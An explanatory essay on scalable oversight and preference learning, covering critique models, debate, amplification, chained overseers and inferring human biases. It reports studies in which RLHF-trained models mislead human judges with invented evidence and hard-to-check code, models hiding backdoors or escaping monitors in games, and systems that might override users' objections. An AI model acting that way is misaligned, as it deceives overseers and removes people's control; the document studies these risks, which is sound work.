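In recursive reward modelling, the help is usually a report on another system's work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to write such reports, called critiques, on summaries. In one example, a story describes an unusually quiet king who does all the work himself, and a summary says it is set in a medieval kingdom. A useful critique points out that the story is set in a video game, which is clear only from the text's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

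Labellers tried to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages they had not seen before. Some also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws, most of them minor, and took only slightly longer.

To check whether labellers were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without it. The writers of those summaries judged 71 per cent of the critiques from assisted labellers to be valid, compared with 73 per cent from unassisted labellers. Help therefore produced more criticism of about the same quality, though labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

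McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written for users. To train their critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, described each one, then rated critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. They also tested the bugs on an earlier critic and tried to choose ones it missed at least once in three attempts.

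The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. Raters, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time for inserted bugs and 63 per cent for naturally occurring bugs.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its critique and deleted what they disagreed with raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than those people wrote alone. Any critic faces a trade-off to some degree, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. McAleese and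 colleagues could adjust the length of the list, but they did not know what balance would be best for training.

They also ran a less precise test on answers of all kinds that one contractor had rated flawless. When a version of CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time. Part of this difference must come from selection, since the 24 per cent covers only answers where the critic had claimed to find a fault.

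Neither study trained a new model on the improved judgements to see whether it behaved better. McAleese and colleagues assumed that it would, but warned that critics may introduce biases, and that consistent biases could make training worse. They describe their work as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often identify a bad answer without producing a critique that explained why it was bad, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

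### One adviser or two opponents

Unlike a critic, which is supposed to find faults, an adviser recommends an answer and may defend it even when it's wrong. In what researchers call consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. This resembles ordinary chatbot use, and researchers usually compare debate with it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with a single adviser on nine tasks of 128 questions each, covering reading, mathematics, science, logic and images. The judges were language models, usually weaker than the advisers and debaters. When the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were more accurate with debate on every task.

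Doing better than an adviser who is wrong half the time is a low standard, so the comparison with judges who answered without help is more informative. In the reading tasks, where only the debaters could see the text, most judges did better with debate than by guessing at the contents. They did better still when they could read the text themselves. In the other text tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had a small advantage or none. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges would improve with training in judging debates, since language models are trained far more on answering questions directly.

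They also considered advisers that defend the answer they would have chosen themselves. In the text tasks without a hidden passage, the adviser chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, and judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. A judge who always agreed would also be right 84 per cent of the time but would never correct the adviser. Training on those verdicts would reinforce every mistake the adviser already makes. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges rejected its wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected a few more right ones.

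The results with human judges are less consistent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which both people and language models judged less accurately with an adviser than with debate. Here too, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and many of the human errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But Kenton and colleagues note that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in the first experiments with human debaters, and that a later experiment found it effective with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

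### Convincing without being correct

The models in these experiments argued as instructed, but training also gives a system many chances to learn what convinces people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined what models learn in this way when nobody tells them to mislead anyone. This field began with RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human approval.

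The researchers recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers about long passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge code. Each judge saw work from models before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training the models made the judges approve more of their work, but the share that was correct hardly rose. The judges also accepted many more of the wrong answers.

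| What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments like those that had persuaded earlier judges of the same task | 41% | 65% |
| Answers like those that chatbot users prefer | 47% | 70% |
| Programs that pass the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The last reward stood in for human judgement, because the judges in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The trained model wrote code that was hard to read, so the judges relied even more on their tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one case, a program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program was clearly laid out and passed 58 per cent of the full set, but it failed the judge's first test. On reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and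 stopped contradicting itself.

The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain these errors. A reward based on true correctness produced far fewer misleading answers, so the problem came from rewarding human approval. The models were small, even for 2024, and the judges had little time and no AI assistance. A good AI critic might have caught many of the bugs. But CriticGPT also learned from human approval, and in subjects where nobody can plant a known flaw, the same training could teach a critic to make complaints that only sound right.

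Stronger models can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 written conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and received bonuses for changing people's minds. The AI systems still shifted opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, people gave about 21 pence in the pound more to charity after talking to an AI system than after a neutral conversation, and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

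The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

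Policy questions have no answer key, so the experiment measures changes of opinion, which need not be errors. Each person also heard from only one side, whereas an opponent in a debate could challenge the false claims just as fast. The original debate proposal already limited the number and length of statements, and these results are a good reason to keep such limits. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the average shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is of little help in training, where a judge gives a verdict straight after reading.

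### Sixty-four answers in a row

Suppose that AI help works well, and that each answer a person relies on has a 99 per cent chance of being right. In amplification, dividing a question in two, then dividing each part in two, and so on six times, produces 64 questions at the lowest level. If the conclusion depends on all 64 answers and mistakes are independent, the chance that every answer is right is

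$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

A common repair is to ask three copies of the model each question and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, so it is right with probability

$$1 - \big(3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3\big) \approx 0.9997$$

and the chance that all 64 majority answers are right is about 98 per cent. Tripling the number of answers has almost removed the problem.

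The repair depends on the three copies making different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same training, so if that training included an outdated price for tram tracks, all three may give it. Suppose each copy is still wrong 1 per cent of the time, but all three make some of the same mistakes.

| Share of mistakes that all copies make together | Chance that all 64 majority answers are right |
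|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One in ten | 92% |
| Half | 72% |
| All | 53% |

Extra copies hardly help with shared mistakes. If half of the mistakes are shared, even a thousand copies would raise the chance only to about 73 per cent.

A similar problem appeared in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. The researchers combined four people's answers by multiplying each person's probabilities, which treats the people as independent. On 84 of the exam questions, the combined vote gave its answer a probability of 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right. Individual overconfidence explains part of this gap, but all four people had also consulted the same assistant, which may have led them to make the same mistakes. Voting raised accuracy on exam questions by about 9 percentage points when people worked alone and by only 3 when they had the assistant. The pattern was reversed on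 the story questions, so with only four people per group, the experiment can't show how much the assistant made their mistakes alike.

This arithmetic overstates the risk in one respect, because few real conclusions depend on every answer being correct. A person comparing a tram line with a busway could get one neighbourhood's passenger numbers slightly wrong and still choose the better design.

### Imperfect copies

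Christiano divides the task of correcting errors into two problems. Reliability amplification aims to reduce a system's occasional random failures, most simply by having several copies vote. Security amplification deals with rare inputs on which the system fails nearly every time. Voting doesn't help with these, because every copy receives the same bad input. Christiano has explored dividing the input until each copy receives only a small, simple piece, since a short message has less room for something misleading. But each copy may then lack context it needs, as Ought's judges of film reviews did.

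Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in his 2018 exchange with Christiano. He accepted that an exact imitation of a well-meaning person would be as trustworthy as the person, but he expected exact imitation to be harder to achieve than superhuman intelligence. He thought any imperfection could bring back the dangers of ordinary reinforcement learning. Amplification would then build larger systems out of copies that each had small, unintended flaws.

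Christiano replied that he was not aiming for exact imitation. He hoped that the amplified overseer could recognise bad behaviour because it was more capable than the model in training, and that other techniques could reduce a model's worst failures. He had also become less hopeful about using a group of models to detect a bad one. They disagree partly about what kind of mistakes to expect. A group of copies can easily outvote one copy's random mistake, but a flaw that training puts into every copy will also be present in the copies that help with oversight.

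### Critiques of critiques

Few experiments have repeated the help and measured the result at each level. One exception is a 2025 study of recursive self-critiquing by Wen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied misleading answers). Its 32 participants first answered exam questions. Others then saw two of the answers to a question and gave their own verdict on it, called a critique. At the next level, people also saw two of these critiques, and at the last level they also saw two critiques of critiques. In another version, the questions were too hard for most of the participants, and AI models wrote all the answers and critiques that people saw before giving the final verdict.

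| What the person saw | Maths, human work | English, human work | Maths, AI work | English, AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 66% | 49% | 44% | 34% |
| Two answers | 83% | 58% | 53% | 59% |
| Two critiques as well | 91% | 61% | 56% | 67% |
| Two critiques of critiques as well | 94% | 67% | 55% | 64% |

The columns for AI work use the smaller of two models. People who judged human work became more accurate at every level. A verdict at the last level takes about seven times as much work as a single answer, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven people who answer alone. Such votes were right 86 per cent of the time in maths and 57 per cent in English, so the critiques improved accuracy beyond what voting achieved.

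The dip at the last level for AI work is too small to mean much. Each task had 64 questions, and accuracy fell by one question in maths and two in English. With a larger model, it fell by three in maths. The gains at the higher levels are also often only a few questions. Still, people added less to the AI's own work as the levels rose. In English, a person with two critiques was about 5 points more accurate than the critiques, but at the next level slightly less accurate than the AI's critiques of critiques. The AI models were also poor at criticising critiques, so people had weaker material to work with at the last level than in the human version.

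### A chain of overseers

People took part at every level of that study. A longer chain might use a trusted model to oversee a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would hold. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it, and give both an Elo rating as in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the other system's is H, the overseer wins with probability

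$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H - G)/400}}$$

Every step must succeed, because a system that gets past its overseer would then oversee the next one. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is therefore the product of the steps' individual success probabilities.

Adding steps narrows the gap at each step but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and overseers have a 200-point advantage in the game when the two sides are equally capable. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, the formula gives these results.

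| Steps | Gap in the game at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best but improve the odds only slightly. If the game gave overseers no advantage, a single step would be best, because the overseer would have less than an even chance at every step. Repetition helps only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight, which is a version of Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than doing.

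Engels and colleagues then measured how skill rises with general ability in four games between language models. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In the code game, an overseer looks for a back door that another model has hidden in a program. In the wargame, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape its monitor, while a third model narrates what happens. In debate, the overseer is the judge. The table gives the estimated chance of success against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with the best number of steps for each game.

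| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden back doors | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable judges judged better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. With back doors, by contrast, more capable models succeeded more often at inserting them, mainly because more of their back doors worked, while more capable overseers were hardly better at finding them.

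These percentages are rough. They come from lines fitted to games between models, with no people involved, and a model that acts out an escape in a story may be unable to escape in reality. The debate result also comes from one set of questions, and more capable judges did hardly any better on another set. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. If success at one step made success at the next more likely, the true figures would be higher. But the estimated chance of success falls further in all four games for systems more than 400 points ahead.

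## Can a person's biases be told apart from their goals?

Inverse reinforcement learning would need a model of human thinking for very hard tasks. Christiano and colleagues call this model "not identifiable", because nobody observes people's true preferences. Even with unlimited data, more than one combination of goals and mistakes could explain the same actions.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If an observer knows only that the student started 30 days before the deadline and took 32 days, their conclusion about the student's goal depends on how well they think the student estimates time.

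| How long the student thinks work takes | Expected length of the work | When the student meant to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 125% of the true time | 40 days | 10 days late |
| The true time | 32 days | 2 days late |
| 75% of the true time | 24 days | 6 days early |
| Half the true time | 16 days | 14 days early |

The dates fit all four rows equally well. Most people would still choose one of the last two, because they know that people tend to underestimate how long a task will take.

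### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. If π is what the person does in every situation, then

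$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees a person's behaviour π and wants to recover their reward function R. For any π and any R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner could produce π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any goal without an assumption about the planner.

Watching a person for longer does not help, because the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning is less serious, because an observer can remove most of it by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different settings.

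Three of the possible explanations are extreme. Applied to the student's decision to start 30 days ahead, they look like this.

| Explanation | Value of starting 30 days ahead | Value of starting on another day | How the student chooses | What an assistant should do next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Make sure the student starts 30 days ahead |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Starts 30 days ahead whatever the goal | Anything, since nothing matters |
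| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Stop the student from starting 30 days ahead |

All three predict the student's decision perfectly. The same construction works for a person's whole life, by assigning a value of 1, 0 or −1 to whatever they do in each situation.

A scientist can usually ignore a choice between two theories that always make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, points out that data never change the relative probability of such theories. By Bayes' theorem, if explanations A and B both predict everything the person does, then

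$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

so the observer ends with the odds they started with. For predicting the student's behaviour, it makes no difference which explanation is right. For helping the student it does, because the fully rational and anti-rational explanations call for opposite actions.

The possible loss is large. Write Reg(π′, R) for how much worse a system does by following the plan π′ than by following the best possible plan, as measured by R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any plan π′,

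$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi'', R)$$

If the worst plan could lose the person 100 points, every plan could lose them at least 50 under some reward function consistent with their behaviour.

### Simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Preferring the simplest theory does not exclude the idea that the student always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that by this measure extreme explanations like this one are among the simplest.

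A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one more step to produce the behaviour, which is to apply one to the other. And a program that produces the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the extreme explanations. For example, the fully rational one says "give 1 point for whatever the person does, and maximise points". Putting the two steps together, for every explanation (p, R) that fits the behaviour,

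$$K(\text{extreme explanation}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where c is a small number in any reasonable programming language. No explanation of the behaviour can be much simpler than the extreme ones.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats every goal as its reverse, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

because the two reversals cancel out. A student who wants to meet the deadline and plans accordingly does the same things as one who wants to miss it but plans as if they wanted to meet it. The second description needs only two extra minus signs.

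Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. If the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity might not favour the extreme explanations, but it still would not distinguish the sensible explanation from its reverse.

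### What an observer could assume

People judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The researchers call these normative assumptions, because they include beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An AI system would need some too, and the researchers hope that a few simple ones would let it infer the rest from data.

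The usual assumption is that people are nearly rational. This rules out the anti-rational student but not the fully rational one, who did exactly what they wanted. To rule out the fully rational student as well, the observer has to limit the possible goals, for example by assuming that the student cares about when the paper is finished and not about the starting date itself.

An observer could also begin with tasks where the goal is known, learn what mistakes the person makes there, and use this to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. Economists use a similar method. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's rewards, beliefs and patience cannot all be determined from their choices alone. But in some cases the reward can be assumed. For example, a player serving in a match presumably wants to win, so a researcher can assign a reward of 1 to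 a win and 0 to a loss and, with some further restrictions, infer what the player believes about each shot's chances of success.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest another possibility, which is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one pair of cards could beat. Bob bets as if he has that pair, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has it.

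The two goals are opposites, and both explain the call. An observer could tell which goal Alice had if they could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. For a computer program, they might be able to see this by reading the code, provided that the names in it mean what they seem to. For a person, they would have to know what each pattern of brain activity represents.

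### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with simulated people. Each one moved around a grid with some squares worth visiting and others worth avoiding, and every move had a chance of slipping sideways. Some gave in to nearby temptations, while others foresaw the temptation and took a detour. Overconfident people walked close to dangerous squares, underconfident people stayed unnecessarily far away, and short-sighted people never noticed a distant prize.

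The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planner, predicting a person's moves from the map and the value of each square, without specifying which biases to expect. They then worked backwards through the network, adjusting the values until the predicted moves matched the real ones.

In one version, the learner was first given the value of every square on some maps, so it could learn people's biases before inferring any goals. In the other, it was given no values, and instead assumed that people were close to rational and learned their biases and goals together.

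Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracies hurt performance far more than learning the biases helped. An exact planner that assumed near-rationality worked better, even when that assumption was somewhat wrong. The network's inaccuracies were a severe problem even when the learner knew some of the goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine data with what researchers already know about human biases.

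More accurate networks could reduce this disadvantage, but both versions would still need their assumptions, including the shared assumption that a person plans in the same way on every map. Shah and colleagues consider this reasonable for variations of one task, but they think people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who underestimates how long a paper will take to write may predict the length of their bus journey very accurately.

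### When a bias helps, and when a wrong model misleads

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, provided that the learner knows the bias. In their example, a rational driver merges into traffic in the same way whether or not they care about speed, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed tries to pass on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly merges and stays in lane. An observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can therefore tell from one manoeuvre which preference they have.

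Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, given enough data. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses. Very strong biases often made inference worse.

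The researchers used simulated people partly because they could not have checked their answers with real ones. If they had asked real people to state their goals, biases could have affected those statements too. Christiano and colleagues raised this problem, and it applies to experimenters as much as to AI systems. Because the people were simulated, the results do not show whether real people's biases are informative in this way.

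A learner with the wrong model did much worse. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated systematic biases as random error, its conclusions could be less accurate than the probabilities it started with. This can happen in the doughnut example, where a learner that ignores temptation grows more certain of the wrong answer with every meal it observes.

Chan and colleagues found evidence that a learner assuming the right kind of bias did better than one assuming random error, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. The example of the student's paper shows why this might be so. Suppose the student thinks work takes half as long as it does, and so planned to finish 14 days early. An observer who believes the student expects work to take 75 per cent of the real time is wrong by eight days but still realises that the student hoped to finish early, while one who assumes no bias is wrong by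 16 days and thinks the student meant to be late.

Assuming the wrong kind of bias can be worse than misjudging a bias's strength. Shah and colleagues imagine an observer who attributes a student's late nights of writing before a deadline to a weakness for immediate pleasures, and so concludes that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant that drew the same conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

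Even a correct bias model has a drawback. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person is not fully rational, a system designed to satisfy the person's goals can do so better by taking decisions away from them. If the bias model were wrong, the system would have the same reason to take control, and it might interpret the person's objections as further signs of bias.

### Modelling one kind of mistake

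Recent work has mostly studied particular kinds of mistake. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who chooses badly at first because they are still learning, such as a newcomer trying out routes to work. They assume that the person improves over time, and in one version that the average loss from the person's mistakes shrinks towards zero. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the person's goals, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Their assumption does not fit a bias that lasts, such as one that makes a student late with every paper.

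*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) deals with evaluators who misunderstand what an AI system did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it was holding the ball and approved. If the learner had a model of the viewers' beliefs, it could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

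In their model, a piece of work has various features, and a person cares about each to some degree. Let wᵢ be the value the person puts on feature i, fᵢ how strongly the feature is really present, and bᵢ how strongly the person believes it is present. Then

$$\text{score} = \sum_i b_i w_i, \qquad \text{true worth} = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

One example is a computer program with a security flaw that the evaluator misses. Suppose the evaluator values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −5.

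| Program | What the evaluator believes | Score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, with a hidden flaw | It works | 2 | −3 |
| Works, with an obvious flaw | It works but has a flaw | −3 | −3 |

An ordinary reward model would learn to reward the first program. A learner that accounts for the evaluator missing the flaw instead infers that working code is worth 2. This program alone doesn't show how the evaluator values flaws, and the learner might even infer that they are good. The second program is working code with a visible flaw, and the evaluator gave it −3, so the flaw must be worth −5. The learner can then work out that the first program is also worth −3, although the evaluator gave it 2.

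The correction depends on knowing what the evaluator believed. A learner with only the two scores could not distinguish an evaluator who missed the first flaw from one who liked that kind of flaw. Lang and Forré accept that nobody could describe a person's beliefs exactly, but prove that a broader model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent everything an exact model can and the feedback leaves no ambiguity within the broader model.

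Lang and Forré propose building such a model from a large AI model, whose internal representations seem to contain many human concepts. The AI model would have to recognise flaws that people miss and represent that people miss them. Lang and Forré call this second requirement the most speculative part of their proposal, which they have worked out only in theory. Their main model also assumes that people score correctly given what they believe, so it does not cover temptation or the effects of a question's wording.

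### Whether asking people avoids the problem

Amplification does not need to infer a hidden goal, because the system learns from an answer that anyone can observe. But someone still has to decide that this answer, with whatever biases affected it, is the right one to learn.

Suppose a person prefers the busway if they read about costs first, and the tram line if they read about passengers first. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A designer could pick an order, or put the questions to many people in different orders and take the majority view, but the answers alone do not show which procedure is best.

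Debate requires a similar decision. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which people disagree about the rational answer. Some participants changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. Debate relies on the verdict the judge gives after hearing the arguments. This makes sense if an argument has exposed a mistake, but we can't tell from the change of mind whether the argument did that or was merely persuasive.

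Like inverse reinforcement learning, recursive reward modelling usually relies on a formula that treats people's errors as random. This assumption is more plausible for a person who has read several reports from assistants than for a student who stays up late. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises debate and sandwiching experiments for assuming that people's choices reflect their true preferences, and notes that researchers often treat systematic biases as a fault in the data that better collection could fix.

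Sandwiching experiments in effect use tasks with known goals. When people answer exam questions, researchers can assume they want the correct answer and count anything else as a mistake. If a form of help reduces these mistakes, that is a reason to trust it on questions about transit policy, but only if people make similar mistakes when weighing values. Shah and colleagues' doubt that biases carry over from one task to another applies here too.

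The methods fail in different ways. If distillation works perfectly, a system trained by amplification can copy a person's mistakes, but it cannot conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they say. A learner that models the person's biases can reach that conclusion if its model is bad, though a good model could let it correct mistakes that amplification would copy. Debate and recursive reward modelling reward a system for winning approval, so training can lead it to seek out the biases that produce approval.

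Researchers could also combine the approaches. An assistant could point out the flaws it finds in a program, and a belief model like Lang and Forré's could account for those the evaluator still misses. The belief model would then have fewer mistakes to account for, but these would be mistakes that neither the evaluator nor the assistant had noticed.

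## What each scheme asks of the people who take part

Under any of these methods, a mistake that neither a person nor their assistant notices becomes part of what the system learns. But the methods give people different work, so people can make different mistakes. The last column of the table follows from how each method trains the system, not from an experiment comparing the roles.

| Role | What the person sees | Must they be able to do the task? | How much they supply | Most harmful failing |
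|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (debate) | Short statements from both sides, along one line of argument | No | Perhaps millions of verdicts for a very capable system | A bias that debaters can exploit |
| Divider and combiner of questions (amplification) | The question, small parts of any long document, and replies to their own subquestions | Not alone, but with helpers | Thousands of divisions for toy tasks, far more for real ones | Leaving out a question that matters |
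| Assisted evaluator (recursive reward modelling) | Finished work and assistants' reports on it | No | Unknown; thousands of comparisons for a video game | Approving work that only looks good |
| Demonstrator (inverse reinforcement learning) | Their own situation | Yes, at least roughly | A few actions in toy settings, unknown for real ones | A regular mistake that the learner takes for a goal |
| Author of objectives (inverse reward design) | The settings they test, and the system's behaviour there | No | One reward function, or one for each setting | Accepting bad behaviour in a tested setting |

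A judge has to follow arguments they could not have thought of, which takes patience and a willingness to drop a bias once somebody points it out. They can judge without knowing the subject, but only if they have something to check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of two debaters who have seen a coin land and a judge who has not, where nothing either debater says can help the judge.

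Dividing questions takes more initiative, because nobody prompts the person to ask about the residents who would lose their bus stop. Christiano and colleagues expect a model to need far more examples of people dividing questions for real tasks than the thousands it needed for toy ones.

The assisted evaluator has several jobs. Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which each manager only evaluates the people directly below. The user teaches the employees their work, teaches the managers how to evaluate it, and gives the chief executive instructions. Evaluators must recognise good work at every level and keep their standards steady. People are generally bad at keeping standards steady when they give an agent numerical rewards, because they tend to reward progress. They may give a clumsy attempt a high reward when the agent is a beginner and a low one when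 it is an expert, so a reward model trained on both gets contradictory information about the same behaviour.

Nobody knows how much feedback a hard task would require. It depends on how well the reward model generalises to cases people have not judged. One alternative is to label existing material. Leike and colleagues estimate that labelling every full-length film in a large online database would cost about 50 million dollars, assuming 500,000 hours of film, ten hours of work per hour of film, and pay of 10 dollars an hour.

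Demonstrators need the most skill at the task itself, because a useful demonstration comes from somebody who already knows roughly how to behave well. An evaluator need not be an expert. Even an expert's actions may not show what made them successful, such as an analogy with a problem in another field. Leike and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for systems that copy people, but a learner inferring goals from the same actions could miss the analogy too. A transit system poses a more basic difficulty, because passengers can show how they use the buses they have, but no resident can demonstrate a tram network.

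The designer of an objective knows what they want only implicitly, as Mindermann and colleagues put it, and must recognise good behaviour when a test produces it. Inverse reward design can work even if the designer never thought of lava. It works much less well if the robot tramples a flower bed during a test and the designer doesn't notice, because the robot then treats trampling as close to what the designer wanted. When there is a separate reward function for each setting, Ratner and colleagues assume that the designer works out each one independently. If the designer copies a penalty from one garden to the next, the robot counts one mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

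### Oversight through very short messages

In the simplest version of amplification, a person has between 15 minutes and a day for each question and reads as much as they can in that time. Christiano came to worry that some messages, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, might turn a well-meaning person against the task. That person could then pass the message on to others. The danger grows with the number of people. If each question is divided into three, there are 59,049 people at the tenth level. If each of them has a one in 100,000 chance of meeting such a message, the chance that at least one does is about 45 per cent.

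His remedy is low-bandwidth oversight, in which each person sees only a short message from a fixed list. For longer material, people use pointers, which they can pass on without looking at the contents. He guessed that a list of 10⁸ messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10⁸ combinations, and seven or eight give about 10³⁰.

If the list of possible messages is short, people can check it for dangerous ones in advance. At ten seconds per message, a thousand people working eight hours a day could check all 10⁸ in about 35 days, but no workforce could check 10³⁰. However, a lookup table of a person's replies to every message on a short list could do that person's job, so low-bandwidth oversight can accomplish only what a large collection of lookup tables could.

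People who see only small pieces of a task can't use most of what they know but can't explain. A translator who reads a whole sentence notices its tone and hears when a phrase sounds wrong, but would have little chance to do either when reading two words at a time. Christiano accepts that people working this way would translate worse, and suggests that they could learn to use ordinary translators' work safely. Wei Dai objects more broadly that such a system would not reason like a human at all, because people can use much of their knowledge only when they see the whole task.

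People would have to replace that knowledge with explicit procedures, and a procedure can go wrong in ways that a person using common sense would notice. Suppose somebody divides "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best by those values?" A system that follows this harmless-looking division acts on its own estimate of the user's values, and may carry on when the user objects.

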